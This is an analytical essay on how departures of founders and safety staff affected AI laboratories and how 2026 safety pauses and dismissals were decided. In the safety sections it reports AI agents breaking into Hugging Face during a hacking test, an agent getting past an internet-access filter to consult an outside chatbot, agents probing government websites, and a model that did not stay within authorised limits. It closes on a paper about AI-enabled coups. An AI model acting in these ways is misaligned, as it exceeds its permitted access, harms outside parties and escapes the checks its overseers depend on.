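Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research when he and six colleagues left over disagreements about safety, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). They knew how to build OpenAI's best model. Five of the seven, including first author Tom Brown, were among the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors. Brown had led OpenAI's research engineering, according to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders*.

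No large company paid for the move. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, led a $124 million funding round in May 2021, and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried led a larger one a year later.

OpenAI did very well over the next two years. It released its programming model Codex in August 2021, finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched ChatGPT that November. Sales of employees' shares valued the company at about $14 billion in 2021 and $29 billion in early 2023. Anthropic has said it had a version of Claude by summer 2022 and held it back for more safety testing. When Claude 2 came out in July 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described Claude as very similar to OpenAI's models, and found this unsurprising because its makers had worked at OpenAI.

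The departure later hurt OpenAI through competition from Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). At the end of March 2025, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, almost five times as much as Anthropic. By October, OpenAI was valued at 2.7 times as much as Anthropic ($500 billion against $183 billion). In the spring of 2026, Anthropic overtook OpenAI, at $965 billion against $852 billion.

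No damage was visible at OpenAI a year after the split, so one year is too short to measure this kind of loss. But over five years, many other things can also affect a laboratory. If the seven had stayed, another rival might have taken the same customers, and the seven might not have done their best work because they disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety.

### OpenAI's losses in 2024

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after helping to dismiss Altman. John Schulman, another co-founder, who had led much of the work to turn trained models into useful assistants, moved to Anthropic in August. On 25 September Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, announced her resignation, as did Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice-president of research. Murati took 20 colleagues with her, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions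 from investors after talent exodus*.

Investors put large sums into the departing leaders' new companies. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion within months. Exame's *Executivos deixam startup de Mira Murati e retornam à OpenAI* (2026) reports that Murati's Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion from investors including Andreessen Horowitz, Accel, Nvidia and the trading firm Jane Street. Nvidia had also invested in OpenAI, the laboratory Murati had left.

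OpenAI didn't struggle to raise money either. A week after Murati resigned, it announced a funding round at a $157 billion valuation, and a year later it was valued at $500 billion. Jakub Pachocki had already succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, and Mark Chen took over most of McGrew's work. Both had been at OpenAI for years. In December 2024 the company announced o3, a much stronger successor to o1.

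OpenAI also showed signs of trouble. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that GPT-5 was behind schedule and very expensive to develop. The research firm SemiAnalysis claimed in November 2025 that OpenAI had not completed a full-scale pretraining run for a widely deployed new model since GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, the month Sutskever left. Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. SemiAnalysis was treating GPT-4.5, a large and costly model that OpenAI offered to developers for only a few months, as a failure.

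A slow decline in pretraining is roughly what one would expect if losing Sutskever resembled losing a star scientist. But OpenAI was also moving effort and chips to models that reason at length, which gave it faster gains at the time, so it might have neglected pretraining even if everyone had stayed.

### The executive exits of 2026

Between April and mid-July 2026, 11 executives and project leaders left OpenAI, by 智东西's count. Two more left in August, according to Expansión (2026): Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, after eight years, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, after eight months.

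Most of the 13 did not run the training of OpenAI's main models. The Indian Express (2026) reports that Kevin Weil, Bill Peebles and Srinivas Narayanan announced on 17 April that they were leaving. Weil led a science team of about ten people, which OpenAI was merging into other groups. Peebles had built Sora, a video generator that OpenAI had shut down the month before. In his farewell he wrote that "cultivating entropy is the only way for a research lab to thrive long-term". OpenAI had stopped making video products before Peebles left, so his departure can't be why it stopped.

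Several others left for reasons unrelated to their projects. Fidji Simo, the company's second-in-command, became a part-time adviser because of her health, and three executives divided up her work. Two people with senior safety roles left in July. Lightcap was valuable partly because he knew the company's customers. He told Bloomberg that during the crisis of November 2023 he contacted more than 40 major customers within 48 hours to reassure them. A successor can learn the job of chief operating officer fairly quickly, but won't have the relationships with customers that Lightcap built over eight years.

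These departures did not put investors off. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion just before the departures began, and Bloomberg reported at the end of September that the company was trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. OpenAI released its strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, but much of the work on it must have been done before the later departures.

### What OpenAI's record scores can show

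Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The zero point is arbitrary, but differences between scores give a rough idea of how fast a laboratory is improving. The table uses scores from Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra, and leaves out smaller records in between.

| OpenAI model | Score | Gain per year since the previous row | Who left in the meantime |
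|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 125.8 | – | – |
| o1, December 2024 | 142.3 | 9.5 points | Sutskever, Schulman, Murati, McGrew, Zoph |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150 | 11.5 points | Researchers whom Meta hired that summer |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 167 | 15.8 points | At least 13 executives and project leaders |

OpenAI improved faster after the departures of 2024 than before them. However, Epoch estimates that the best models from all companies have improved by about 15 points a year since 2024. At that rate, OpenAI would have gained about 10 points between o1 and GPT-5, but it gained 7.7, a shortfall equal to about two months of progress. This does not show that Sutskever's or Murati's departure slowed OpenAI, because the result depends heavily on which two models one compares, and Epoch has revised o1's score by 0.4 points.

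The effect of the departures on OpenAI is hard to isolate, because there is no version of the company that kept its people to compare it with, and it also changed in other ways. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that its computing capacity had grown from 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to about 1.9 in 2025. That threefold increase could easily have masked the effect of losing a few researchers. OpenAI also continued to benefit from work that people had done before they left. For example, it credited Sutskever as a contributor to o1, which it released after his departure.

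A real effect might also be too small to see. Coauthors of scientists who died lost at most about 8% of their output on average. If OpenAI's progress slowed by 8%, from 15 points a year to 13.8, after a year it would be 1.2 points behind where it would otherwise have been, or about one month of progress.

Economists' usual method, comparing OpenAI with similar companies that kept their staff, doesn't work well here because the people who left OpenAI joined or founded those companies. If their departure lowered OpenAI's score by two points and raised Anthropic's by two, the gap between the companies would change by four points. A researcher who treated Anthropic as an unaffected control would then estimate OpenAI's loss at twice its true size.

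### xAI after its co-founders left

Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 with 11 others, and all 11 had left by the end of March 2026. Three left in 2024 and 2025, one to join OpenAI and another to start an investment firm. Mint's *Elon Musk's xAI has lost all 8 of its original co-founders* names the other eight, who left from January 2026 onwards, including Manuel Kroiss, who led pretraining, and Ross Nordeen, Musk's main operational deputy, who was the last to leave.

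Most of the eight left in the weeks after SpaceX merged with xAI in February, in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion. The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk’s xAI founding team fully exits* (2026) attributes the exits mainly to the merger and the reorganisation that followed. The deal probably also made leaving easier financially, since the founders now held shares in a company that was about to go public.

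Musk said in March that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it. If he was replacing its leaders because he already thought the laboratory was failing, its poor position would be a cause of the departures as well as a result. Several of the people he put in charge of important projects in February had also left by the end of March.

Five months later, Musk told the staff of Cursor that xAI had "fallen behind", according to five unnamed insiders cited in Pearl (2026), *Not ‘Used to Losing’*. SpaceX had just bought Cursor, a coding company, for $60 billion, almost a quarter of what xAI had been worth in February. SpaceX also got Cursor's product and customers, so only part of that price counts as the cost of catching up. xAI kept releasing models, including Grok 4.6 that August. In November SpaceX laid off about 60 people who worked on its image and video generator,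 according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

xAI no longer has a market price of its own. SpaceX listed in June at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), and most of that was for other businesses. But xAI's data centres have clearly kept their value without its founders, though partly by running a competitor's models. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month for SpaceX's computing once all of it is available in December 2026, Hindustan Times reports, or about $37 billion a year.

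### Two young laboratories that lost co-founders

Thinking Machines Lab had six co-founders and lost three of them within its first year. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025. On 14 January 2026 Murati told a staff meeting that she had dismissed Zoph, by then her chief technology officer. Her reasons, according to The Decoder's summary of reporting by The Information, were poor performance and talking to competitors. Co-founder Luke Metz and researcher Sam Schoenholz resigned by text message before the meeting ended.

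OpenAI announced almost immediately that it had hired all three. According to Exame, Simo said the move had been in preparation for several weeks, so it is hard to tell whether Zoph's dismissal caused his departure or only brought it forward. Two more people left the next day, and four of the five people who left that week went to OpenAI.

Thinking Machines Lab had been trying to raise money at a valuation of $50 billion. Those talks failed, according to DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*, a machine-generated news brief that calls for caution. By June, Meta had hired five members of the founding team, a wider group than the co-founders. Murati had replaced Zoph with Soumith Chintala, who had come from Meta, and she showed the laboratory's first model of its own, which handles sound, text and video almost in real time. Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup’s A.I. Model in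 First Interview Since OpenAI* (2026) quotes her as saying that decision-making "should not hinge on one person", though her own vote reportedly outweighs those of all the other directors.

Thinking Machines Lab recovered better than its investors may have feared in January. In September it was reportedly discussing a round of $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*). Other reports gave a smaller sum, and The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* gives a minimum of $1 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion. In early November the laboratory was preparing to raise $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation, even though a third of the team had left, according to *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026).

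That price is 20% below the $50 billion that Thinking Machines Lab wanted before Zoph left, but more than three times its valuation in mid-2025. No investor is known to have agreed to $50 billion, so the first comparison is shaky. The increase since mid-2025 owes a lot to the market. Over roughly the same period, the price that OpenAI could ask rose almost fivefold, from $300 billion to $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's valuation rose more than thirtyfold. Thinking Machines Lab became more valuable after it lost half its founders, but its valuation grew more slowly than those of its competitors. If Nvidia does provide half the money, the laboratory will also have become more dependent on a backer while trying to replace the people it lost.

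Safe Superintelligence lost its chief executive, Daniel Gross, to Meta at the end of June 2025. Meta had first tried to buy the company, but Sutskever refused. Investors had valued it at $32 billion that April, when it had no product and only a few dozen staff. Sutskever took over as chief executive. Gross had mostly handled business and fundraising, while Sutskever was the scientist investors were betting on, so the company kept the person it most needed. It had still not released a model by the end of 2025, so outsiders could not compare its work before and after Gross left.

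### Scientists who left Meta and Alibaba

Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI research laboratory in 2013 and shared the Turing Award in 2018, announced in November 2025 that he would leave. His new company, AMI Labs, works on systems that learn how the physical world behaves. It raised about $1 billion in March 2026 from investors including Nvidia.

Meta released a new flagship model, Muse Spark, in April. The release is weak evidence about LeCun's importance, because he wasn't in charge of Meta's language models and had long argued that such models would not lead to human-level intelligence. Although he was the company's most famous scientist, he may not have been a key person by the definition used here.

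The team that wrote Meta's 2023 paper on its first Llama model is a better test. Only three of the 14 authors still worked at Meta by mid-2025, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, and two of the others had helped to found Mistral. Several had left before Llama 3 came out in 2024 and succeeded. Llama 4 then disappointed developers, although Meta had plenty of money and chips throughout. The departures may have contributed, which would suggest that a rich company can't simply buy its way past such losses, but if so, the damage took a long time to show.

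Lin Junyang announced in March 2026 that he was stepping down as technical leader of Qwen, a family of models that the Chinese technology company Alibaba lets anyone download. Other senior members of the team left at around the same time. Alibaba put its chief executive, Eddie Wu, on a new group overseeing the work, and within weeks it released the first Qwen3.6 models, which the team must have mostly developed while Lin was still there. Judging by OpenAI and Meta, any harm from the departures would not show in Qwen's models until 2027 or later.

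### Whether size explains who coped

A laboratory's value is the sum of K, the value of what it already has, and T, the value of what investors expect its people to build. If the people who leave account for a fraction d of T, the laboratory's value should fall by a fraction dT/(K + T). When Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, K was little more than the cash, so T was about $10 billion. Losing people who accounted for 30% of T would have cut its value by 25% (0.3 × 10 ÷ 12). At a laboratory where customers, chips and finished models make up half the value, the same loss would cut it by 15%. A large laboratory also has more people, so d is usually smaller. If d were 5% at such a laboratory, and T were still half the value, the value would fall by only 2.5%.

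| Laboratory and departure | What it had besides its people | Models afterwards | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020–21 | Microsoft's computing, little revenue | Codex, ChatGPT, GPT-4 | $14 billion in 2021, $29 billion in early 2023 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Microsoft's computing, revenue of about $4 billion | o3, GPT-5 | $157 billion, then $500 billion a year later |
| OpenAI, April to August 2026 | Several suppliers of computing, far more revenue | GPT-6 Astra | $852 billion, then reportedly seeking $1.4 trillion |
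| xAI, January to March 2026 | Huge data centres, SpaceX's money | New Grok models, but "fallen behind" | $250 billion in February, no separate price since |
| Thinking Machines Lab, October 2025 to January 2026 | $2 billion raised, one product | Its first models of its own | $12 billion in 2025, seeking $40 billion in November 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence, June 2025 | At least $1 billion raised, no product | None by the end of 2025 | $32 billion just before |
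| Meta, November 2025 | Advertising revenue, very large data centres | Muse Spark | Too large for one exit to show |
| Alibaba, March 2026 | Retail and cloud revenue, its own data centres | Qwen3.6 | Too large for one exit to show |

The prediction about value is reasonably well supported. OpenAI raised money easily after each set of departures, while Thinking Machines Lab had to wait most of a year and ask for less. Inflection and Adept also support it, since both stopped competing at the frontier after their licence-and-hire deals, although they were already short of money.

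Size explains much less about which laboratories kept making the best models. xAI had far more compute than OpenAI did in 2021, but it fell behind while OpenAI moved ahead. Thinking Machines Lab was tiny and still produced its first model within months of losing three co-founders.

Experienced successors may matter more. OpenAI replaced Sutskever and McGrew with people who had worked with them for years and who stayed. At xAI, some of the replacements left within weeks, and by spring none of Musk's co-founders remained to explain how the laboratory's systems worked. Thinking Machines Lab falls in between, since Chintala was new to the company but Schulman, one of the most experienced people in the field, was still its chief scientist.

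This reading is plausible, but there are too few cases to confirm it. Large laboratories tend to have more experienced deputies, so it is hard to separate the benefit of size from the benefit of having successors. xAI's deputies may also have left because the laboratory was doing badly. No large laboratory has yet lost its leader and all the obvious successors while it was doing well, which would be a cleaner test.

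### Anthropic's seven founders

Newmoney reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes having all seven founders still in its leadership as unusual in the industry. It is unusual, since eight of OpenAI's 11 founders had left by the end of 2024, half of Thinking Machines Lab's by January 2026, and all of xAI's except Musk by March. Anthropic also describes its focus on its mission as a competitive advantage that helps it attract talented people.

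Recruitment figures give this some support. SignalFire's 2025 study found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and nearly 11 times more likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. SignalFire noted that a fashionable new company would attract people anyway. Staying is also easier when a company's revenue grows about tenfold a year, so some of Anthropic's stability probably comes from its success.

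A laboratory also does not need to keep its founders to succeed. OpenAI built a business of similar size while losing most of its founders. All eight researchers who wrote Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design used in nearly every modern language model, had left Google by 2023, and its Gemini models still compete with the best.

Anthropic's retention of all seven founders is evidence of unusual loyalty if each decides independently whether to stay, but not if they would only leave as a group. OpenAI lost eight of its 11 founders in nine years, which is equivalent to each founder having a 13.4% chance of leaving each year. If Anthropic's founders had faced the same risk and decided independently, the chance that all seven would still be there after five and three-quarter years would be about 0.3%. If they would only leave as a group, it would be 44%.

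Departures among Anthropic's seven founders are presumably partly linked. Two are siblings, some have known each other for more than a decade, and they have already left one employer together. Whatever has kept them together also makes it more likely that several would leave at once. If each founder decided independently and they left at OpenAI's rate, Anthropic could expect to lose about one a year, which it could plan for. If they left only as a group, at the same rate, it would have a 13.4% chance each year of losing its chief executive, president, chief science officer, chief architect and head of computing at the same time. The expected number of departures is the same in both cases, but in the second no founder would be left to take over another's work.

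Money has become a weaker reason for Anthropic's founders to stay together. After more than five years most of their shares have probably vested, so a founder who left would lose little money, though they would lose their say over the special voting share. The founders' holdings are also almost equal, which removes one common cause of quarrels. According to figures in Financial Express, the largest holding in the amended prospectus, Dario Amodei's 245.3 million shares, is only 1.6% bigger than the smallest. The first version of the filing had put him slightly below five of the others. At the opening price of $111.50, each founder's holding was worth about $27 billion.

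The seven could also pay for a new laboratory themselves. In 2021 they needed investors to provide $124 million. Their combined shares were worth about $190 billion at the opening price, and after giving away the 80% they have pledged, they would still have about $38 billion, or 19 times what Thinking Machines Lab raised in its first round. They would be in a stronger position to start again than any previous group that has left a laboratory, although they couldn't sell so much stock quickly without driving down the price and would have to wait for chips like anyone else.

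Anthropic has taken a step to limit the damage if a founder leaves. In October 2025 it hired Rahul Patil from the payments company Stripe as chief technology officer, and Sam McCandlish, the founder who had held that job, became chief architect, according to Observer. McCandlish could therefore still answer questions while Patil settled in. Losing one founder might now hurt Anthropic no more than losing Sutskever hurt OpenAI.

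Losing most of them would be much worse. Newmoney reports that the company warned in its prospectus that departures of senior executives could undermine its culture. Anthropic would still have Claude, its customers and its computing contracts, so it would not collapse overnight as a young start-up might. But its spending commitments, mostly for computing, are so large that it can only meet them if its revenue keeps growing for years. Even a slow decline of the kind OpenAI could absorb in 2024 might leave Anthropic with more computing than it could pay for.

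## Safety decisions, staff pressure and automated research

A laboratory with huge computing bills has a strong reason to release its next model on time. In one recent quarter, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The company told investors that its safety measures could slow it relative to less cautious competitors. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused training or held back a model in 2026. As far as outsiders can tell, each company's leaders made these decisions themselves, under rules the company had written.

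### Who paused training at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates dangerous abilities, such as hacking, as High or Critical. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development. Under the version published in April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees who work under the chief executive, makes a recommendation. The chief executive or someone he appoints then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that OpenAI had just put all its safety governance under this group, whose leaders serve one-year terms.

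In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the software company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability, the first of its models to reach that level. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted.

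On 20 September an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to the filter incident, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

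OpenAI's board and the Foundation's safety committee could have reversed any of these decisions or ordered a longer pause, but there is no public sign that either intervened. The framework may not have required the August pause, because OpenAI had not yet rated Astra Critical. If it did not, the company's leaders chose to pause and could have continued.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge and its six-week delay

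Anthropic was worth about $4 billion, according to the blogger itbb in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, when it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It pledged to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it replaced the policy and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change was defensible, because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one, but it removed the promise in the circumstances where keeping it would hurt Anthropic most.

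Under the earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a designated safety officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees could object, but they had no veto, and the directors they had chosen did not yet hold a majority of the board. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 provides for published risk reports and outside reviewers, and includes an appendix on commitments that depend on what competitors do.

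Amodei returned to the subject on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators working inside laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. thezvi took its October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too.

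However, Anthropic disclosed in the same filing's risk factors that it had recently delayed the pretraining of a new model by more than a month, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for as long as it took to be confident that the systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, as quoted by Hindustan Times.

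Amodei gave details in a second essay on 30 November, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. No safety incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, or about 1.7 points on Epoch's index at the recent pace of about 15 points a year.

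Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The company also kept releasing products, including two new models ten days before its listing. The blogger still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic had already accepted a longer delay when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, adds that the company was moving a significant number of researchers to safety work, which may set it back more than the six weeks.

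Anthropic made these choices when it could afford them. thezvi notes that it still had most of the money it had raised from investors. Its share price rose about 7% on the day of the second essay, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Nobody has yet seen Anthropic delay a model after a bad quarter, and Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would remain if the company missed a revenue target.

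| Decision in 2026 | Who decided | Rule that applied | Who could have overruled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training, August and September | OpenAI's leaders, apparently | Preparedness Framework, which may not have required it | The board and the Foundation's safety committee |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI's leaders, apparently | Preparedness Framework | The board; the committee could also have stopped a release the leaders wanted |
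| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February | The board, if it followed the policy's own procedure | The policy, which let the board change it | Nobody directly; the board only had to consult the Trust |
| Anthropic commits to outside evaluators, September | Amodei announced it | None; a voluntary promise | Anthropic's board |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | Anthropic's leaders, apparently | A higher standard that the company set for itself | The board, on which the Trust fills four of seven seats |

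Boards can cancel safety delays as well as order them, so it matters whose interests the directors have in mind. itbb argues that boards, regulators and resigning researchers have little influence over the decision to postpone a training run, except where a board answers to something other than the share price. OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's Trust are both meant to make that exception possible. But Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR (*Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026) that Anthropic's founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trustees in a dispute over, for example, whether to spend a few more months testing a model.

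### What happened when safety leaders left OpenAI

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Fortune later reported that the team had never received the promised computing power. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its research groups, and that this would bring safety researchers closer to the models they were meant to study.

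Fortune (2024) named eight other researchers who had left by August, including John Schulman, who had taken over the alignment work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, estimated that about half of the roughly 30 people working on long-term risks had gone. Aleksander Madry led OpenAI's preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, until the company moved him to a job on AI reasoning. OpenAI told CNBC that he would still work on safety in the new job (*OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*). His successor on the preparedness team, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post within a year, and OpenAI divided the work among several teams.

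In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded another team, which had advised the company on how ready it and the world were for more powerful AI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, said he was leaving because he could do more useful and less biased research outside. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier laboratory was ready, according to CNBC's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*. OpenAI supported his decision and reassigned his colleagues.

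OpenAI reorganised again in July 2026, merging its safety teams with its research division. Expansión reports that Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems, left during the reorganisation. Mia Glaese took charge of the combined safety work, with Saachi Jain as interim head of Safety Systems. Joshua Achiam, who once led teams working on safety and the company's mission, left the same month after almost nine years. He said he could pursue AI safety from outside a frontier laboratory. The merger might give safety researchers more say over how OpenAI trains its models, but may also make it harder for them to object to the research division's plans.

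These departures do not seem to have stopped a training run or a release. When a safety leader resigns, the people who train OpenAI's models are still there to continue the work, and she can no longer object from inside the company. Leike and Schulman also strengthened a competitor by moving to Anthropic. Anthropic has lost safety staff too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*.

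### The dismissals of October 2026

At the start of October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI had let outside organisations METR and Redwood Research examine internal records about the attack. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI.

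In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied leaking anything. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that they could be next.

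The three fired researchers wrote to OpenAI's board and to three oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They asked the company to keep working with outside researchers and to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring. They also said their dismissal was making former colleagues afraid to speak.

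OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, agreed with the letter about monitoring, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces the full statement.

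Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI has not said what information it accuses the researchers of mishandling, and an employer can have good reasons to keep that private. The researchers have not seen a written accusation to rebut. Both accounts could also be partly true, because someone whose job is to talk to an outside auditor can easily share more than a manager would like. Whatever OpenAI's motive, employees who don't know what they are allowed to share are likely to say less to auditors. OpenAI's contracts with outside assessors should provide some evidence, since giving them wide access would make it harder to argue that the company wanted less scrutiny.

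### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned later that autumn after three and a half years at OpenAI, and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. He had helped to draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He complained mainly about the culture in which people applied the company's safety rules. He wrote that OpenAI released systems and strengthened its safeguards after problems appeared, and that it moved from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care.

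Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he also wanted better science on whether models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable ones. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thought he should have stayed and fought for change, but had found it nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving.

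OpenAI answered that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and monitoring models earlier in training, and that it does pause training or hold back models when it needs to slow down. The events of 2026 partly support both sides. OpenAI paused twice, but each time after its agents had already done something they should not have, which is the pattern Robinson described. GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for OpenAI, because the company found the problem in its own tests and shelved the model before the public could use it.

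### The employees' letter of July 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the industry to control how fast it develops its most capable systems. Two years earlier, current and former OpenAI employees had signed an open letter in which they argued that financial incentives lead AI companies to avoid effective oversight and that company-designed governance could not change this, CNBC reported. They also asked for protection for people who speak out.

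The July letter had support at the top of the industry within two months. Amodei's September essay had almost the same title. Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction". At the end of September, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI signed an accord with President Trump in which they promised to police themselves. The accord set no common limit on the pace of development and had no legal force.

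It is hard to say how much the letter contributed to any of this. Anthropic had already offered in June to slow down if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches, so its leaders did not get the idea from the letter. The attack on Hugging Face also happened in July, and would have worried executives even if no employee had written to them. The letter may have made it easier for Amodei and Altman to speak in favour of slowing down, since they could expect many of their staff to agree, but that is a much weaker effect than forcing them to do something they opposed.

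The OpenAI staff who threatened to leave in 2023 had more bargaining power than the 1,100 signatories. The OpenAI staff were asking one board to reverse one decision, nearly all of them signed, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. No board can slow the whole industry. Even if all 1,100 signatories had worked at Anthropic, they would have been only about a fifth of its 5,300 employees, and they would be a smaller share of the combined staff of several laboratories. The signatories also had nowhere obvious to go, because an engineer who leaves one laboratory over the pace of development and joins another is still contributing to that pace.

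Staff also have a financial reason to avoid delays. NPR reports an estimate that Anthropic's employees hold $232 billion of equity, an average of about $44 million each. If a delayed model lowered the share price by 5%, the average employee would lose about $2.2 million on paper. Individual holdings probably vary widely, and many employees have pledged shares to charity. But people with that much at stake may well be slower to demand a pause than to defend a popular chief executive.

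### How automated research could weaken staff pressure

Staff can put pressure on a laboratory's leaders only if the leaders need them. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this idea to governments and companies. They point out that anyone who wanted to seize power has always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems could do the same work, a small group would need fewer people to cooperate.

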